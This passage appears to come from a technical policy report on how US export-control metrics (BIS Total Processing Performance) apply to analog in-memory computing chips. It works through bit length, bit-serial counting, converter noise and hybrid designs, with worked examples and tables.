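A chip can store a value in digital memory with more bits than its array uses in the multiplication. For example, a chip might store activations in 8 bits but drop the two lowest bits before a 6-bit DAC. The activations then enter the multiplication with 6 bits, so 6 seems the better choice for the input bit length, although the datasheet may list the chip as an 8-bit device.

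### The bit length of a stored weight

A weight's bit length is harder to measure because the weight is a physical property of a cell. If a cell has a fixed number of levels that the chip can set and distinguish, the exporter can convert that number into bits. Sixteen levels make 4 bits and 256 make 8. A cell with 20 levels falls between 4 and 5 bits. BIS has not said whether a bit length can be a fraction, but all its examples are whole numbers, and a digital number with 20 possible values needs 5 bits.

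When a conductance can take any value in a range, its bit length depends on how finely someone chooses to divide that range. Suppose a cell can have any conductance from 0 to 64 microsiemens. If its maker programs it in steps of 4 microsiemens, it has 16 levels, or 4 bits. Steps of 0.25 microsiemens would give it 256 levels, or 8 bits.

The minimum step size depends partly on how much time the maker or customer will spend on programming. Li, Peng and colleagues (2016) note in *A Memristor Crossbar-Based Computation Scheme with High Precision* that an earlier algorithm could set memristors to 8-bit precision but needed hundreds of rounds of writing and reading. The same cell might therefore hold 4 bits after quick programming and 8 bits after slow programming. BIS uses the highest TPP a chip is designed to achieve, so if the maker supports the slow method, that method would probably determine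 the weight's bit length.

Another option is to take the bit length from the format in which the chip accepts its weights. This is easy to check, but it can be misleading if software changes the weights before they reach the cells. If a maker's software accepts 16-bit weights and rounds them to 256 levels, the array multiplies 8-bit weights. Using 16 instead of 8 would double the reference chip's TPP to 1,342.

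Many designs use more than one cell per weight. A conductance cannot be negative, so Haensch and colleagues assume that each signed weight is the difference between two conductances. Two 4-bit cells, with 16 levels each, can represent the 31 whole numbers from −15 to 15, which need 5 bits.

Designers also use bit slicing, which spreads one weight over several lower-precision cells. A weight of 13 is 1101 in binary, and two 2-bit cells can store it as 11 and 01, or 3 and 1. If the input is 6, the two columns produce 18 and 6. Digital logic multiplies the 18 by 4, because it comes from the higher slice, and adds the 6 to get 78, which is 6 × 13.

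| How the array stores a weight | Bits per cell | Bits in the whole weight |
|---|---|---|
| One cell with 16 levels | 4 | 4 |
| Two cells with 16 levels, one subtracted from the other | 4 | 5 |
| Two 4-bit slices | 4 | 8 |
| Eight 1-bit slices | 1 | 8 |

The extra cells also affect the rate. Each cell in the reference chip holds a complete weight. If each weight needed two cells in neighbouring columns, the chip would hold half as many weights and its rate would fall to 41.9 TOPS. Counting both cells as separate multiply-accumulates would bring the rate back to 83.9 TOPS, even though the chip would do only half as much useful multiplication.

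The precision of the weights often does not affect the bit length, because the formula uses only the widest input. If the reference chip has 8-bit DACs, its bit length is 8 whether its weights have 3 bits or 8. Weight precision matters when it exceeds activation precision, as it always does when an array receives activations one bit at a time and its cells hold more than one bit.

### Single steps and whole multiplications

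Bit-serial input feeds an activation to the array one bit at a time, which lets a designer replace the DAC on each row with a simple on/off circuit. According to Haensch and colleagues, analog in-memory designs typically use this method because of the area and energy that precise converters need.

To multiply 6 by 5, for example, the chip splits the 6 into its binary digits, 110, and multiplies each digit by 5, starting with the lowest. The first step gives 0 × 5 = 0. The second gives 1 × 5 = 5, which the chip doubles because the digit is in the twos place. The third also gives 5, which the chip multiplies by 4 because the digit is in the fours place. The total is 0 + 10 + 20 = 30.

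There are two ways to count the chip's operations. The native count treats each physical step of the array as an operation, while the composite count includes only the full multi-bit multiplications that the chip assembles from those steps.

Suppose the reference chip feeds in its 8-bit inputs over eight steps of 12.5 nanoseconds, and its cells still hold 8-bit weights. It finishes a full product every 100 nanoseconds, as before. The composite count therefore gives 83.9 TOPS and a TPP of 671. On the native count, all 4,194,304 cells perform a multiply-accumulate every 12.5 nanoseconds, which gives 671 TOPS. Each operation multiplies a 1-bit input by an 8-bit weight, so its bit length is 8, and the TPP is 5,369.

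Depending on the count, the chip is therefore either well outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b or above the 4800 threshold, which puts it in 3A090.a even if its maker does not design or market it for datacenters. The native count is much higher because splitting the activation into single bits multiplies the rate by eight, while the 8-bit weight keeps the bit length at 8.

To derive the general ratio between the two counts from the formula, let R be the rate of full multiplications in TOPS, a the number of bits in an activation, and w the number of bits in a weight.

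- On the composite count, TPP is R × the larger of a and w.
- If each step multiplies one bit by one bit, a full multiplication takes a × w steps with a bit length of 1, so the native TPP is R × a × w.
- Dividing the native TPP by the composite TPP leaves the smaller of a and w.

For 8-bit activations and 8-bit weights the ratio is 8, and for 8-bit activations and 4-bit weights it is 4. The ratio is the same if the chip splits only the activation into bits and keeps each weight in one cell, because each multiplication then needs only *a* steps, but each step has a bit length of *w*. If the steps use pieces larger than one bit, the ratio is the smaller word length divided by the length of the smaller piece, assuming the pieces divide the words evenly.

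The design that Li and colleagues simulated splits both numbers into pieces and multiplies each piece of one by each piece of the other in a separate cell. With 2 bits per piece, one 8-bit multiplication takes 16 cells, and the native TPP is four times the composite TPP. With 1 bit per piece, one 32-bit multiplication takes 1,024 cells, and the ratio is 32.

The next table applies both counts to versions of the reference chip. Each version has the same number of cells and needs 12.5 nanoseconds per input bit, so an 8-bit input takes 100 nanoseconds.

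| Input per step | Bits per cell | Cells per weight | Composite TPP | Native TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 8 | 1 | 671 | 671 |
| 2 bits | 8 | 1 | 671 | 2,684 |
| 1 bit | 8 | 1 | 671 | 5,369 |
| 1 bit | 2 | 4 | 168 | 1,342 |
| 1 bit | 1 | 8 | 84 | 671 |

The version with 1-bit inputs and 8-bit cells has the largest absolute gap, but it may be less common than the last two. Haensch and colleagues report that simulated arrays with digital storage are most efficient at about 1 or 2 bits per cell, because more bits require larger ADCs. With the same number of cells, a chip storing 1 or 2 bits per cell stays below 1600 on either count.

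### Which count fits the definition

The expression D = A × B + C fits both a single step of a bit-serial array and the full multiplication, so it does not determine which one to count. In a single step, A is one bit of the activation, B is the weight in the cell, and C is the current already on the column. In the full multiplication, A is the whole activation.

BIS's worked example supports the composite count. Internally, an ordinary 8-bit digital multiplier also multiplies each of the eight bits in one number by each of the eight bits in the other. If those 64 one-bit products counted as separate operations, BIS's example chip with 300 MacTOPS would have 19,200 MacTOPS at a bit length of 1, and its TPP would be 38,400. BIS gives the TPP as 4,800, so it evidently counts finished multiplications in digital chips. The same approach gives the bit-serial reference chip a TPP of 671.

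The comparison is inexact because a digital multiplier usually forms its partial products inside one circuit and outputs only the final number. An analog array may send the result of every step through an ADC, so each step is a separate matrix-vector product that the chip could in principle use by itself. This gives the native count some support, although a user who needs an 8-bit multiplication has no use for the result of only one of its eight steps.

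The 2022 rule counted "scalar constituents of composite operations", such as the individual multiplications within a matrix operation. BIS used "composite" for operations on whole vectors or matrices, so the phrase alone did not require exporters to split a multiplication into bits. But the rule also counted bitwise operations, which might have supported counting single-bit steps. BIS removed both passages in 2023, and the current definition counts only multiply-accumulates.

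The US government has previously treated overcounting short operations as a defect. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), an earlier US metric, composite theoretical performance, required exporters to include operations on short words, which overstated the scientific computing capability of some systems by as much as a factor of two. This precedent has limited force because BIS now wants to control AI chips, for which short words are often useful.

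The composite count therefore seems the better reading for a chip that always combines its steps into 8-bit multiplications.

### When a single step is a product of its own

The answer changes if the chip lets users choose shorter activations. BIS requires using the highest TPP for a chip "designed for MAC computation with multiple bit lengths". Bit-serial hardware can easily offer shorter activations, since the chip only has to stop after fewer steps. The following table shows the composite TPP at each activation length for the version of the reference chip with 1-bit steps and 8-bit cells.

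| Activation chosen by the user | Steps | Time per product | TOPS | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 8 | 100 ns | 83.9 | 8 | 671 |
| 4 bits | 4 | 50 ns | 168 | 8 | 1,342 |
| 2 bits | 2 | 25 ns | 336 | 8 | 2,684 |
| 1 bit | 1 | 12.5 ns | 671 | 8 | 5,369 |

If the maker supports 1-bit activations with 8-bit weights, a single step is a complete multiplication. The native and composite counts then both give a TPP of 5,369, which the highest-TPP rule seems to require. Oddly, this means a maker can raise a chip's TPP by adding a less precise setting. With only 4-bit and 8-bit activations, the chip would have a TPP of 1,342, below 1600.

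The TPP also depends on the weight settings. If the chip offers 1-bit activations only with 1-bit weights, the bit length for that setting is 1 and the TPP is 671. But the cells could still hold 8-bit weights, so BIS might ask whether anything prevents a user from combining them with 1-bit activations. A limit in the circuit would be a better answer than one in software, which a buyer might be able to remove.

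Chips that encode activations as pulse lengths can also run faster when the activations have fewer bits. Suppose the reference chip spends 51 of its 100 nanoseconds on the longest 8-bit pulse. With 4-bit activations, the longest pulse takes 3 nanoseconds and the whole product takes 52. The bit length in the formula stays at 8 because the weights are still 8-bit, so the TPP rises from 671 to 1,291.

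Digital chips with bit-serial multipliers raise the same problem. A hypothetical chip with 300,000 such multipliers running at 1 gigahertz might multiply one bit of an 8-bit activation by a full 8-bit weight each clock cycle, taking eight cycles to finish a multiplication. The chip performs 37.5 MacTOPS and has a TPP of 600 if only finished multiplications count, but 300 MacTOPS and a TPP of 4800, exactly the threshold, if every cycle counts as a multiplication. BIS could therefore clarify how to count partial multiplications without writing a special rule for analog hardware.

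### The maker's claims

BIS assumes that a chip's MacTOPS is the highest value its manufacturer claims. This assumption covers only the rate, so a brochure does not determine the bit length. The 2023 and 2025 texts say "in annual or brochure", which is probably a mistake for the 2022 wording, "a manual or brochure".

The same paragraph of the rule also requires exporters to calculate the maximum rate theoretically possible, which can differ from the advertised rate. For example, a cautious maker might advertise the reference chip at 60 TOPS, the speed it measured on a real network. The TPP would be 480 at the advertised rate and 671 at the theoretical maximum of 83.9 TOPS. BIS does not say which figure prevails. The word "assumed" suggests that better evidence could override the advertised rate, so an exporter who knows the hardware can reach 83.9 TOPS would be unwise to rely on the lower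 number.

The opposite problem can arise if the maker of the bit-serial version advertises "671 TOPS" without saying that this refers to 1-bit activations. A customs officer or foundry might reasonably multiply the figure by 8. Qualcomm describes 8-bit integers as the industry standard for quoting TOPS in AI inference, so a reader who sees no precision may assume 8 bits. The same could happen with a figure normalized to 1-bit operations. Makers can reduce the risk by stating the bit lengths of both the activations and the weights beside every rate.

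Some makers publish only energy efficiency, in TOPS per watt, and a research chip may have no brochure. The exporter then has to calculate the rate from the number of cells and the time per matrix-vector product. A maker's headline figure may also leave out the chip's ordinary digital processors, whose TPP the exporter has to add.

According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, as of August 2026 applicants for licenses to export AI commodities had to state the total TPP of each item. BIS encouraged them to support the calculation in a letter of explanation. An applicant with a bit-serial chip could use this letter to give both the native and composite figures and explain the choice between them.

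### Sparsity

Hawkins and Vuduc note that some vendors' chips skip calculations with zeros, but the vendors still count those calculations when they report performance. If a digital chip can skip half the weights in a suitable matrix, its vendor might therefore advertise twice the dense rate that BIS uses.

Most analog arrays gain no speed from zeros in the weights. A cell with a weight of zero still occupies its place in the grid, and the array takes as long to multiply a matrix of zeros as any other matrix. The reference chip runs at 83.9 TOPS whether or not the weights are zero.

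Bit-serial arrays can save time when the activations contain zeros. If all 256 inputs have a 0 in the same binary position, the step for that position adds nothing and the chip can skip it. A chip that skipped half its steps would run at 168 TOPS, and its maker might advertise that as its peak. The rate without skipping seems the right one to use, because the extra speed comes from zeros in the data, as it does with a sparse matrix. The chip's TPP would then be 671 instead of 1,342. However, BIS's note mentions only sparse and dense matrices, and the activations form a vector.

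## How converter resolution and noise set the real precision

An array that takes 8-bit inputs and holds 8-bit weights may return results accurate to only 4 or 5 bits. Each circuit between the input and the digital result adds error, and the total error determines which neural networks the chip can run well. This error doesn't affect TPP, because BIS's bit length depends only on the inputs to the multiplication.

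### From input to digital result

A column of four cells shows where the errors come from. As before, 0.1 volts represents an input of 1, 10 microsiemens represents a weight of 1, and 1 microampere represents a product of 1. The inputs are 3, 1, 2 and 2, and the weights are 2, 3, 1 and 3. The exact answer is 6 + 3 + 2 + 6 = 17, so the column should carry 17 microamperes. The table shows how that current changes through a series of hypothetical errors.

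| Source of error | What happens | Change (µA) | Running total (µA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | Row 1 receives 0.29 V instead of 0.30 V | −0.2 | 16.8 |
| Weight programming | The cell in row 2 starts at 31 µS instead of 30 µS | +0.1 | 16.9 |
| Conductance drift | The cell in row 4 falls from 30 µS to 28 µS | −0.4 | 16.5 |
| Wire resistance | The cell in row 3 receives 0.19 V instead of 0.20 V | −0.1 | 16.4 |
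| Read noise | The cells conduct slightly more than usual during this reading | +0.1 | 16.5 |
| Thermal noise | Random motion of electrons lowers the current | −0.2 | 16.3 |
| ADC rounding | A 5-bit ADC with steps of 1 µA picks the nearest code | −0.3 | 16 |

The chip returns 16 instead of 17. A 4-bit ADC with the same steps would have clipped the result to 15, the top of its range. With steps of 2 microamperes, a 4-bit ADC could cover currents up to 30 microamperes, but it could return only even numbers.

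A DAC can produce only a fixed set of voltages, so the chip rounds each input to the nearest one. Digital chips round their inputs too, but they then multiply the rounded numbers exactly. In an analog chip, the voltage on the row can also differ from its intended value.

Variation in the cells' conductance causes errors. Haensch and colleagues note that identical programming pulses leave different cells with slightly different conductances, and that a single cell's conductance varies from one reading to the next. Conductance also drifts systematically over time, so an array can be less accurate a month after programming than on the first day.

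Wire resistance matters more in large arrays, because the current travels further and loses more voltage on the way. To keep this loss negligible, Haensch and colleagues require that N² × r ÷ R be less than 0.1, where N is the number of rows, r is the resistance of the wire across one cell, and R is the resistance of the cell. If r is 1 ohm, the cells need a resistance of at least 164,000 ohms in an array with 128 rows, and 655,000 ohms in one with 256. But raising the resistance makes the currents smaller and therefore harder to measure accurately.

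Designs that use capacitors avoid some of these problems. They store their weights as bits in SRAM, which do not drift, and manufacturers can make metal capacitors very precisely. According to *SMART-AIMC* (Chen, Stouraiti and Verma, 2026), such designs have largely overcome analog noise, leaving the ADC as the main limit on accuracy. Chen and Verma also work for EnCharge AI, which develops capacitor-based chips, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

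### How many bits an exact result needs

To return an exact result, an ADC needs a separate code for every sum the column could produce. Haensch and colleagues put the minimum resolution at:

log₂(rows) + input bits + weight bits − 2

With 256 rows and 8-bit inputs and weights, this gives 8 + 8 + 8 − 2 = 22 bits. The usual rule for digital chips leaves out the −2 and gives 24 bits. *Fundamental Limits on the Precision of In-memory Architectures* (Gonugondla, Sakr and colleagues, 2020) calls this rule the bit growth criterion.

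The number of bits needed depends on whether the numbers are signed. Unsigned 8-bit numbers need the full 24 bits. Signed 8-bit numbers have only 7 bits of magnitude, so the largest sum is about 256 × 127 × 127, or 4.1 million, which fits in 22 bits plus one for the sign.

In practice, chips come nowhere near either figure. Of the 21 prototypes that Gonugondla and colleagues list, 20 have a stated ADC resolution, ranging from 1 to 8 bits. One uses 8-bit inputs and 8-bit weights with an 8-bit ADC, and another uses 8-bit inputs and 1-bit weights with a 7-bit ADC. These are nominal resolutions, so they do not show how accurate the prototypes' results were.

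A 22-bit ADC with a range of 1 volt would have to distinguish voltages about 0.24 microvolts apart, compared with 3.9 millivolts for an 8-bit ADC. Designers can reduce the resolution needed by feeding in inputs one bit at a time and splitting weights into slices, but the chip then needs many more conversions to complete one multiplication. With 128 rows, 1-bit inputs and 2 bits per cell, the formula gives 7 + 1 + 2 − 2 = 8 bits.

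### Effective number of bits

An ADC with 8 output bits has 256 codes, but noise may make the lowest bits meaningless. Engineers therefore also report a converter's effective number of bits (ENOB), which is the number of bits an ideal converter would need to match its measured noise and distortion.

They begin by measuring the signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio (SINAD), which is the power of a test signal divided by the power of all the errors in the output. They express it in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a ratio of 10, 20 dB is a ratio of 100 and 30 dB is a ratio of 1,000. The chip maker Microchip's *ADC Effective Number of Bits* gives the formula:

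ENOB = (SINAD − 1.76) ÷ 6.02

Each extra bit halves the size of an ideal converter's steps, which cuts the power of the rounding error to a quarter and raises the signal-to-noise ratio by 6.02 dB. The 1.76 dB term comes from using a sine wave as the test signal. For a converter with a SINAD of 38 dB, the formula gives (38 − 1.76) ÷ 6.02, or about 6 effective bits, even if the converter outputs 8 bits.

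Commercial analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) normally have an effective number of bits (ENOB) below their stated resolution. Analog Devices' *Resolution vs. ENOB* describes a customer who objected that the company was selling a 12-bit ADC with an ENOB of only 10.5. The company explains that a real converter's own noise and errors always keep it from reaching the ideal figure for its resolution.

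### Compute signal-to-noise ratio

ENOB describes one converter, but an array's errors also come from its DACs, cells and wires. Researchers measure all these errors together with the compute signal-to-noise ratio. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025) defines this ratio as the variance of the correct results divided by the mean squared error of the array's digitized results.

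Suppose a column adds 256 products of 1-bit numbers, and each input and weight is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A product is 1 a quarter of the time, so the average sum is 64 and the variance is 256 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 48. If a quarter of the chip's results are off by 1 and the rest are correct, the mean squared error is 0.25. The compute signal-to-noise ratio is 48 ÷ 0.25 = 192, or about 23 dB.

Gonugondla and colleagues divide the errors into those from rounding the inputs and weights, those from the analog circuits, and those from the ADC. If the errors are independent, their powers add up:

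1 ÷ total ratio = 1 ÷ input ratio + 1 ÷ analog ratio + 1 ÷ ADC ratio

In one of their simulated examples, 7-bit inputs and weights give an input ratio of 41 dB. The analog ratio is 31 dB and the ADC ratio is 40 dB, so the formula gives a total of about 30 dB. The ENOB formula would convert this to 4.7 bits, although the comparison is loose because that formula assumes a sine wave, which dot-product results are not. One more ADC bit would raise the ADC ratio to 46 dB but the total by less than half a decibel, because most of the error comes from the analog circuits.

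The same example shows why a chip can use far fewer bits than an exact result needs. The bit growth criterion requires 16 to 20 bits, depending on the number of rows, but an 8-bit ADC reaches the 40 dB target if its range covers only the likely sums. The largest possible sum is proportional to the number of rows, while the typical spread grows only with the square root of that number. In the column of 1-bit numbers, the sum can be anything from 0 to 256, but nearly all sums fall between 36 and 92. A 6-bit ADC has 64 codes, enough to give each of those 57 sums its own.

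Kavishwar and Shanbhag take this idea further with an algorithm that chooses where the ADC's steps should fall. Earlier methods chose the steps to make the ADC's output match its input voltage, including any noise. The new algorithm chooses them to make the output match the correct sum, which must be a whole number. If the boundaries between codes lie halfway between whole numbers, an ADC with enough codes rounds a noisy 64.3 back to 64, removing the noise.

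On a simulated SRAM array in a 28-nanometre process, computing dot products of 256 pairs of 1-bit numbers, the algorithm needed 3 fewer ADC bits than earlier methods. The compute signal-to-noise ratio was also 6 dB higher, which halves the typical error. The advantage shrank with larger arrays or a noisier ADC, because noise then often pushed a result past the halfway point.

The result also corrects the 2020 analysis by Gonugondla, Shanbhag and colleagues. They had treated the ADC's rounding as a separate source of noise, which implied that the total ratio could never exceed the ADC's own. Kavishwar and Shanbhag found that it can, because rounding sometimes cancels analog noise. A chip's accuracy therefore cannot be determined from its ADC's bits or ENOB alone.

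### Why each extra ADC bit costs so much

Designers could improve accuracy by using better ADCs, but the energy and chip area these need rise quickly. Haensch and colleagues describe a simulated array with 128 rows and columns in which the ADCs used about 60 percent of the energy and over 80 percent of the chip's area.

Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization*, model the energy of one conversion as:

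(k₁ × ENOB + k₂ × 4^ENOB) × V²

V is the supply voltage, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the manufacturing process. The first term covers the steps of the conversion, since a common type of ADC works out one bit per step. The second term comes from thermal noise. Each extra bit halves the voltage difference between adjacent output levels, so the noise voltage must also halve, which means a quarter of the noise power. That requires a capacitor four times as large, which takes four times the energy to charge.

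The table applies their values for a 28-nanometre process at 0.9 volts to the hypothetical reference chip, which has 64 arrays of 256 columns and converts every column ten million times a second.

| Effective bits | Energy per conversion | Power for all the chip's ADCs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.49 picojoules | 0.08 watts |
| 8 | 0.70 picojoules | 0.11 watts |
| 10 | 1.7 picojoules | 0.27 watts |
| 12 | 14.6 picojoules | 2.4 watts |
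| 22 | 14 microjoules | 2.3 million watts |

The last row extrapolates the model far beyond the converters it describes, but it shows why nobody builds such a chip. Up to about 8 bits, the first term dominates and each extra bit adds little energy. The two terms are about equal at 10 bits, and beyond that each extra bit nearly quadruples the energy.

Rojkov and colleagues propose a design that needs fewer ADC bits when the inputs are floating-point numbers. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. Ordinary analog arrays cannot add numbers on different scales, so the chip first converts them all to wide integers. If a few inputs are very large, the rest occupy a tiny part of the ADC's range. The design adds adjustable capacitors to each cell, so the array can multiply the mantissas and apply the exponents afterwards.

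In Rojkov and colleagues' model of an array with 32 rows, the design lowers the required converter resolution by at least 1.5 bits. The reduction exceeds 6 bits for inputs resembling those in large language models, where about 1 percent of the values are far larger than the rest. For a 4-bit floating-point format, the design uses 23 percent less energy per operation. Rojkov and colleagues simulated the layout of a single cell but did not build an array.

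Their comparison also raises the question of which bit length TPP should use. A 6-bit floating-point number with a sign bit, three exponent bits and two mantissa bits becomes a 10-bit integer if the chip converts it without loss. An ordinary array would then multiply 10-bit inputs, while the new design would multiply the 6-bit numbers directly. If TPP uses the bit length of the number the array receives, the ordinary array's TPP is two-thirds higher at the same rate, although it does the same calculation less efficiently. In practice, designers usually drop some of the lowest bits, which narrows the gap.

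### How much precision neural networks need

Neural networks can tolerate many small errors. Gonugondla and colleagues cite earlier work on image recognition networks, in which layers needed a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 to 40 dB to keep the network within 1 percent of its full accuracy. By the ENOB formula, that range equals roughly 1.4 to 6.4 bits.

Chen and colleagues studied language models on simulated arrays whose ADCs can switch between 9 and 12 bits. The arrays have 512 rows and split 8-bit inputs and weights into 4-bit halves, so the formula for an exact result gives 9 + 4 + 4 − 2 = 15 bits. Because 12-bit conversions use much more energy, they estimated which calculations were most sensitive to rounding and used 12-bit conversions only for those.

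The table shows their results for LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The accuracy column shows the average over seven reasoning and question-answering tests.

| Hardware | Share of conversions at 12 bits | Perplexity | Accuracy | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, 8-bit | none | 5.47 | 66.6% | 1× |
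| Analog, most sensitive parts at 12 bits | 80% | 5.57 | 65.8% | 7.0× |
| Analog, most sensitive parts at 12 bits | about 17% | 7.01 | 59.9% | 9.4× |
| Analog, random parts at 12 bits | about 17% | 11.94 | 47.9% | 9.4× |

With 80 percent of conversions at 12 bits, the analog chip nearly matches the digital one. The last two rows use the same hardware and the same number of 12-bit conversions, but choosing the right calculations to convert at 12 bits reduces perplexity from 11.94 to 7.01. The efficiency figures come from an energy model and cover only the parts of the network that run on the analog arrays. The simulation includes ADC rounding but no drift, wire resistance or other analog noise, so a real chip might do worse.

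Developers can also train a network to tolerate errors. In noise-aware training, they add random errors like those of an analog array as the network learns, which favours weights that still work when the results are slightly wrong. Chen and colleagues cite IBM's 2025 work on analog foundation models as an example. Another method trains the network to produce sums that spread over more of the ADC's range.

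Chen and colleagues avoid retraining because they consider it too expensive for large models. Their method took about 75 seconds on one GPU for LLaMA-2-7B. Retraining may be worthwhile for a company that plans to sell many chips running the same network. In either case, how useful an array is depends partly on software that its maker or customer can change after the sale.

### Why TPP stays the same

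Suppose two versions of the reference chip take 8-bit inputs and run at 83.9 TOPS. One has a compute signal-to-noise ratio of 26 dB, or about 4 useful bits by the ENOB formula, and the other has 50 dB, or about 8. Both have a TPP of 671. The second could run networks that would fail on the first, but BIS would classify both the same way.

A less accurate chip can even have a higher TPP. In the common type of ADC that works out one bit per step, stopping after 4 bits instead of 8 takes about half as long. The reference chip spends 80 of its 100 nanoseconds on conversions, so with 4-bit conversions it would finish a product in 60 nanoseconds. Its TPP would rise from 671 to 1,118, because it would finish products faster and the inputs would still have 8 bits. If the maker offers both settings, the chip's TPP is the figure for the less accurate setting, because the rule uses the highest value.

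Digital chips can also produce inaccurate results, for example by rounding their running totals, and BIS does not adjust TPP for that either. But the inaccuracy is probably greater in analog chips, where designers accept errors in return for lower energy use.

### Whether noise should limit a weight's bit length

An exporter might object that a weight has only as many bits as the cell has distinguishable levels. If a cell can be programmed to 256 conductances but noise leaves only 16 distinguishable, the exporter would count 4 bits instead of 8. BIS's definition gives this argument some support because it refers to the inputs of the multiplication, and in an analog array one of those inputs is the cell's actual conductance, not the number it was programmed to represent.

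It is hard to decide when two levels are distinguishable. Suppose a cell can have any conductance up to 64 microsiemens, and the combined error from programming and read noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 microsiemens. The number of levels the cell can store then depends on how many wrong readings are acceptable.

| Spacing between levels | Levels | Bits | Readings closer to a wrong level |
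|---|---|---|---|
| 2 µS | 32 | 5 | 32% |
| 4 µS | 16 | 4 | 4.6% |
| 8 µS | 8 | 3 | 0.006% |

A memory chip needs an error rate far below any of these, but a neural network might work well at the first one. BIS has not set an acceptable error rate, so an exporter could justify rating the same cell at 3, 4 or 5 bits.

Counting only the levels that can be distinguished in a single cell would also understate what the cells contribute. During a multiplication, the chip measures the sum of a whole column rather than reading each cell separately. Random errors partly cancel in that sum, so small differences between weights can improve the result even when they are undetectable in a single cell.

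The argument matters mainly for bit-serial arrays, where the weights can have more bits than the inputs at each step. The version of the reference chip with 1-bit inputs and 8-bit cells has a TPP of 5,369 if each step counts as a multiplication. If noise reduced the cells to 4 bits, its TPP would be 2,684, below the 4,800 threshold.

A sensible compromise is to count the levels the maker designed the chip to program, without reducing that number for measured noise. An exporter can document the number, and it does not change as the chip ages.

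### A precedent for stand-alone converters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already chosen nominal over effective bits in another entry of the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A001.a.5 sets a maximum sampling rate for stand-alone ADCs in each range of resolutions. The notes in BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) define resolution as the number of bits in the digital output and add that the effective number of bits (ENOB) "is not used to determine the resolution of the ...".

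Whether BIS uses an ADC's resolution or its effective number of bits (ENOB) can decide whether the entry covers it. The 12-bit ADC that Analog Devices' customer complained about takes 500 million samples per second. Under the 2020 text, 3A001.a.5 covers ADCs with a resolution of at least 12 but less than 14 bits if they take more than 400 million samples per second, so it covers this one. If BIS had used the converter's ENOB of 10.5, the limit would have been 600 million, and the entry would not have covered it.

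The express exclusion of ENOB in 3A001.a.5 supports using nominal bits for TPP as well. BIS evidently knew about ENOB, a standard figure on ADC datasheets, and preferred a number that anyone can read from the design. However, 3A001.a.5 concerns a converter's output, whereas TPP has depended only on inputs since 2023. An exporter could also point out that 3A090 has no such exclusion. That argument seems weak, because the TPP definition already specifies which bits to count, without reference to noise.

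The 2020 text refers readers to a separate entry, 3A001.a.14, for chips that contain ADCs, as in-memory chips do, and store or process the digitized data.

### Why effective precision is hard to regulate

A rule based on ENOB would have to specify how to measure it, since the same hardware can give different values. Microchip notes that manufacturers usually present ENOB over a range of input frequencies. Temperature also affects ENOB, because thermal noise power is proportional to absolute temperature. Heating a circuit from 27 to 87 degrees Celsius raises that power by 20 percent, which lowers ENOB by about 0.13 bits if thermal noise is the only error.

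If an array's conductances drift, the result would also depend on when the laboratory tested the chip. A newly programmed array might meet a threshold that it would miss six months later. Reprogramming could then restore its accuracy, so the later result would understate what the owner could do with the chip.

Array size also complicates the measurement. According to Chen and colleagues, the share of the ADC's range that a typical signal uses is proportional to 1 ÷ √rows. An array with four times as many rows therefore loses about one effective bit if nothing else changes. Software can offset part of this loss when a network does not fill the array. In the design Chen and colleagues simulated, the chip copies the inputs and weights into unused rows to strengthen the signal, then divides the result by the number of copies.

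The largest differences may come from the workload. Chen and colleagues also tested image recognition networks, using 12-bit conversions for the most sensitive calculations and choosing how many by the same rule for each network. ViT-Base scored 80.9 percent, close to its 81.8 percent on digital hardware. ViT-Large, a bigger version of the same network, fell from 83.4 percent to 2.3 percent, but recovered to 83.1 percent with a larger share of 12-bit conversions. A regulator testing the first setting could therefore have judged the hardware nearly as good as a digital chip or useless, depending on which network they ran.

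Measuring compute signal-to-noise ratio doesn't require choosing a neural network, which is partly why Kavishwar and Shanbhag recommend it. The ratio still depends on the inputs and weights used in the test, because they determine how widely the correct results vary.

Makers would also have an incentive to test their chips under unfavourable conditions. A hypothetical datacenter chip that runs at 400 TOPS has a TPP of 3200 at its nominal 8 bits. If BIS accepted an ENOB of 3.9 instead, its TPP would be 1560, just below the lowest threshold in 3A090. The buyer could then improve the chip's accuracy with better calibration or software, without changing the hardware that BIS had classified.

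## Hybrid designs that share the work between analog and digital circuits

Many analog in-memory chips do part of their arithmetic in digital circuits. A designer can give the two kinds of circuit different tasks, split each multiplication between them by bits, or have an analog circuit produce a rough answer that a more precise circuit corrects. TPP is a sum over processing units, so it fits a division by tasks better than the other two approaches.

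### Different tasks for different circuits

Analog arrays work best when their weights rarely change, because rewriting the cells takes time and energy and wears some of them out. Most layers of a neural network use fixed weights, but attention, the step in which a language model compares each word with the others, does not. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes attention as the only part of a transformer, the usual design for language models, that multiplies data by data. Designers often use a digital unit for attention, control and activation functions (simple functions such as replacing negative numbers with 0).

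The chip in *MXFormer* (2026) holds the weights in analog arrays and reads the arrays' outputs with 10-bit ADCs. Digital logic on the chip then converts the readings to a 4-bit floating-point format. With 10-bit ADCs, the network stays within 1 percent of its all-digital accuracy, while 8-bit or 9-bit ADCs cause large losses. The ADCs' 10 bits do not count toward TPP, because they describe an output and the next multiplication takes 4-bit inputs.

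To rate a hybrid chip, an exporter calculates a TPP for each processing unit and adds them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes this sum as TPP1 + TPP2 + … + TPPn. Suppose the reference chip, with its 64 analog arrays, also has a digital block that runs at 20 TOPS on 16-bit numbers.

| Unit | TOPS | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog arrays | 83.9 | 8 | 671 |
| Digital block | 20 | 16 | 320 |
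| Whole chip | | | 991 |

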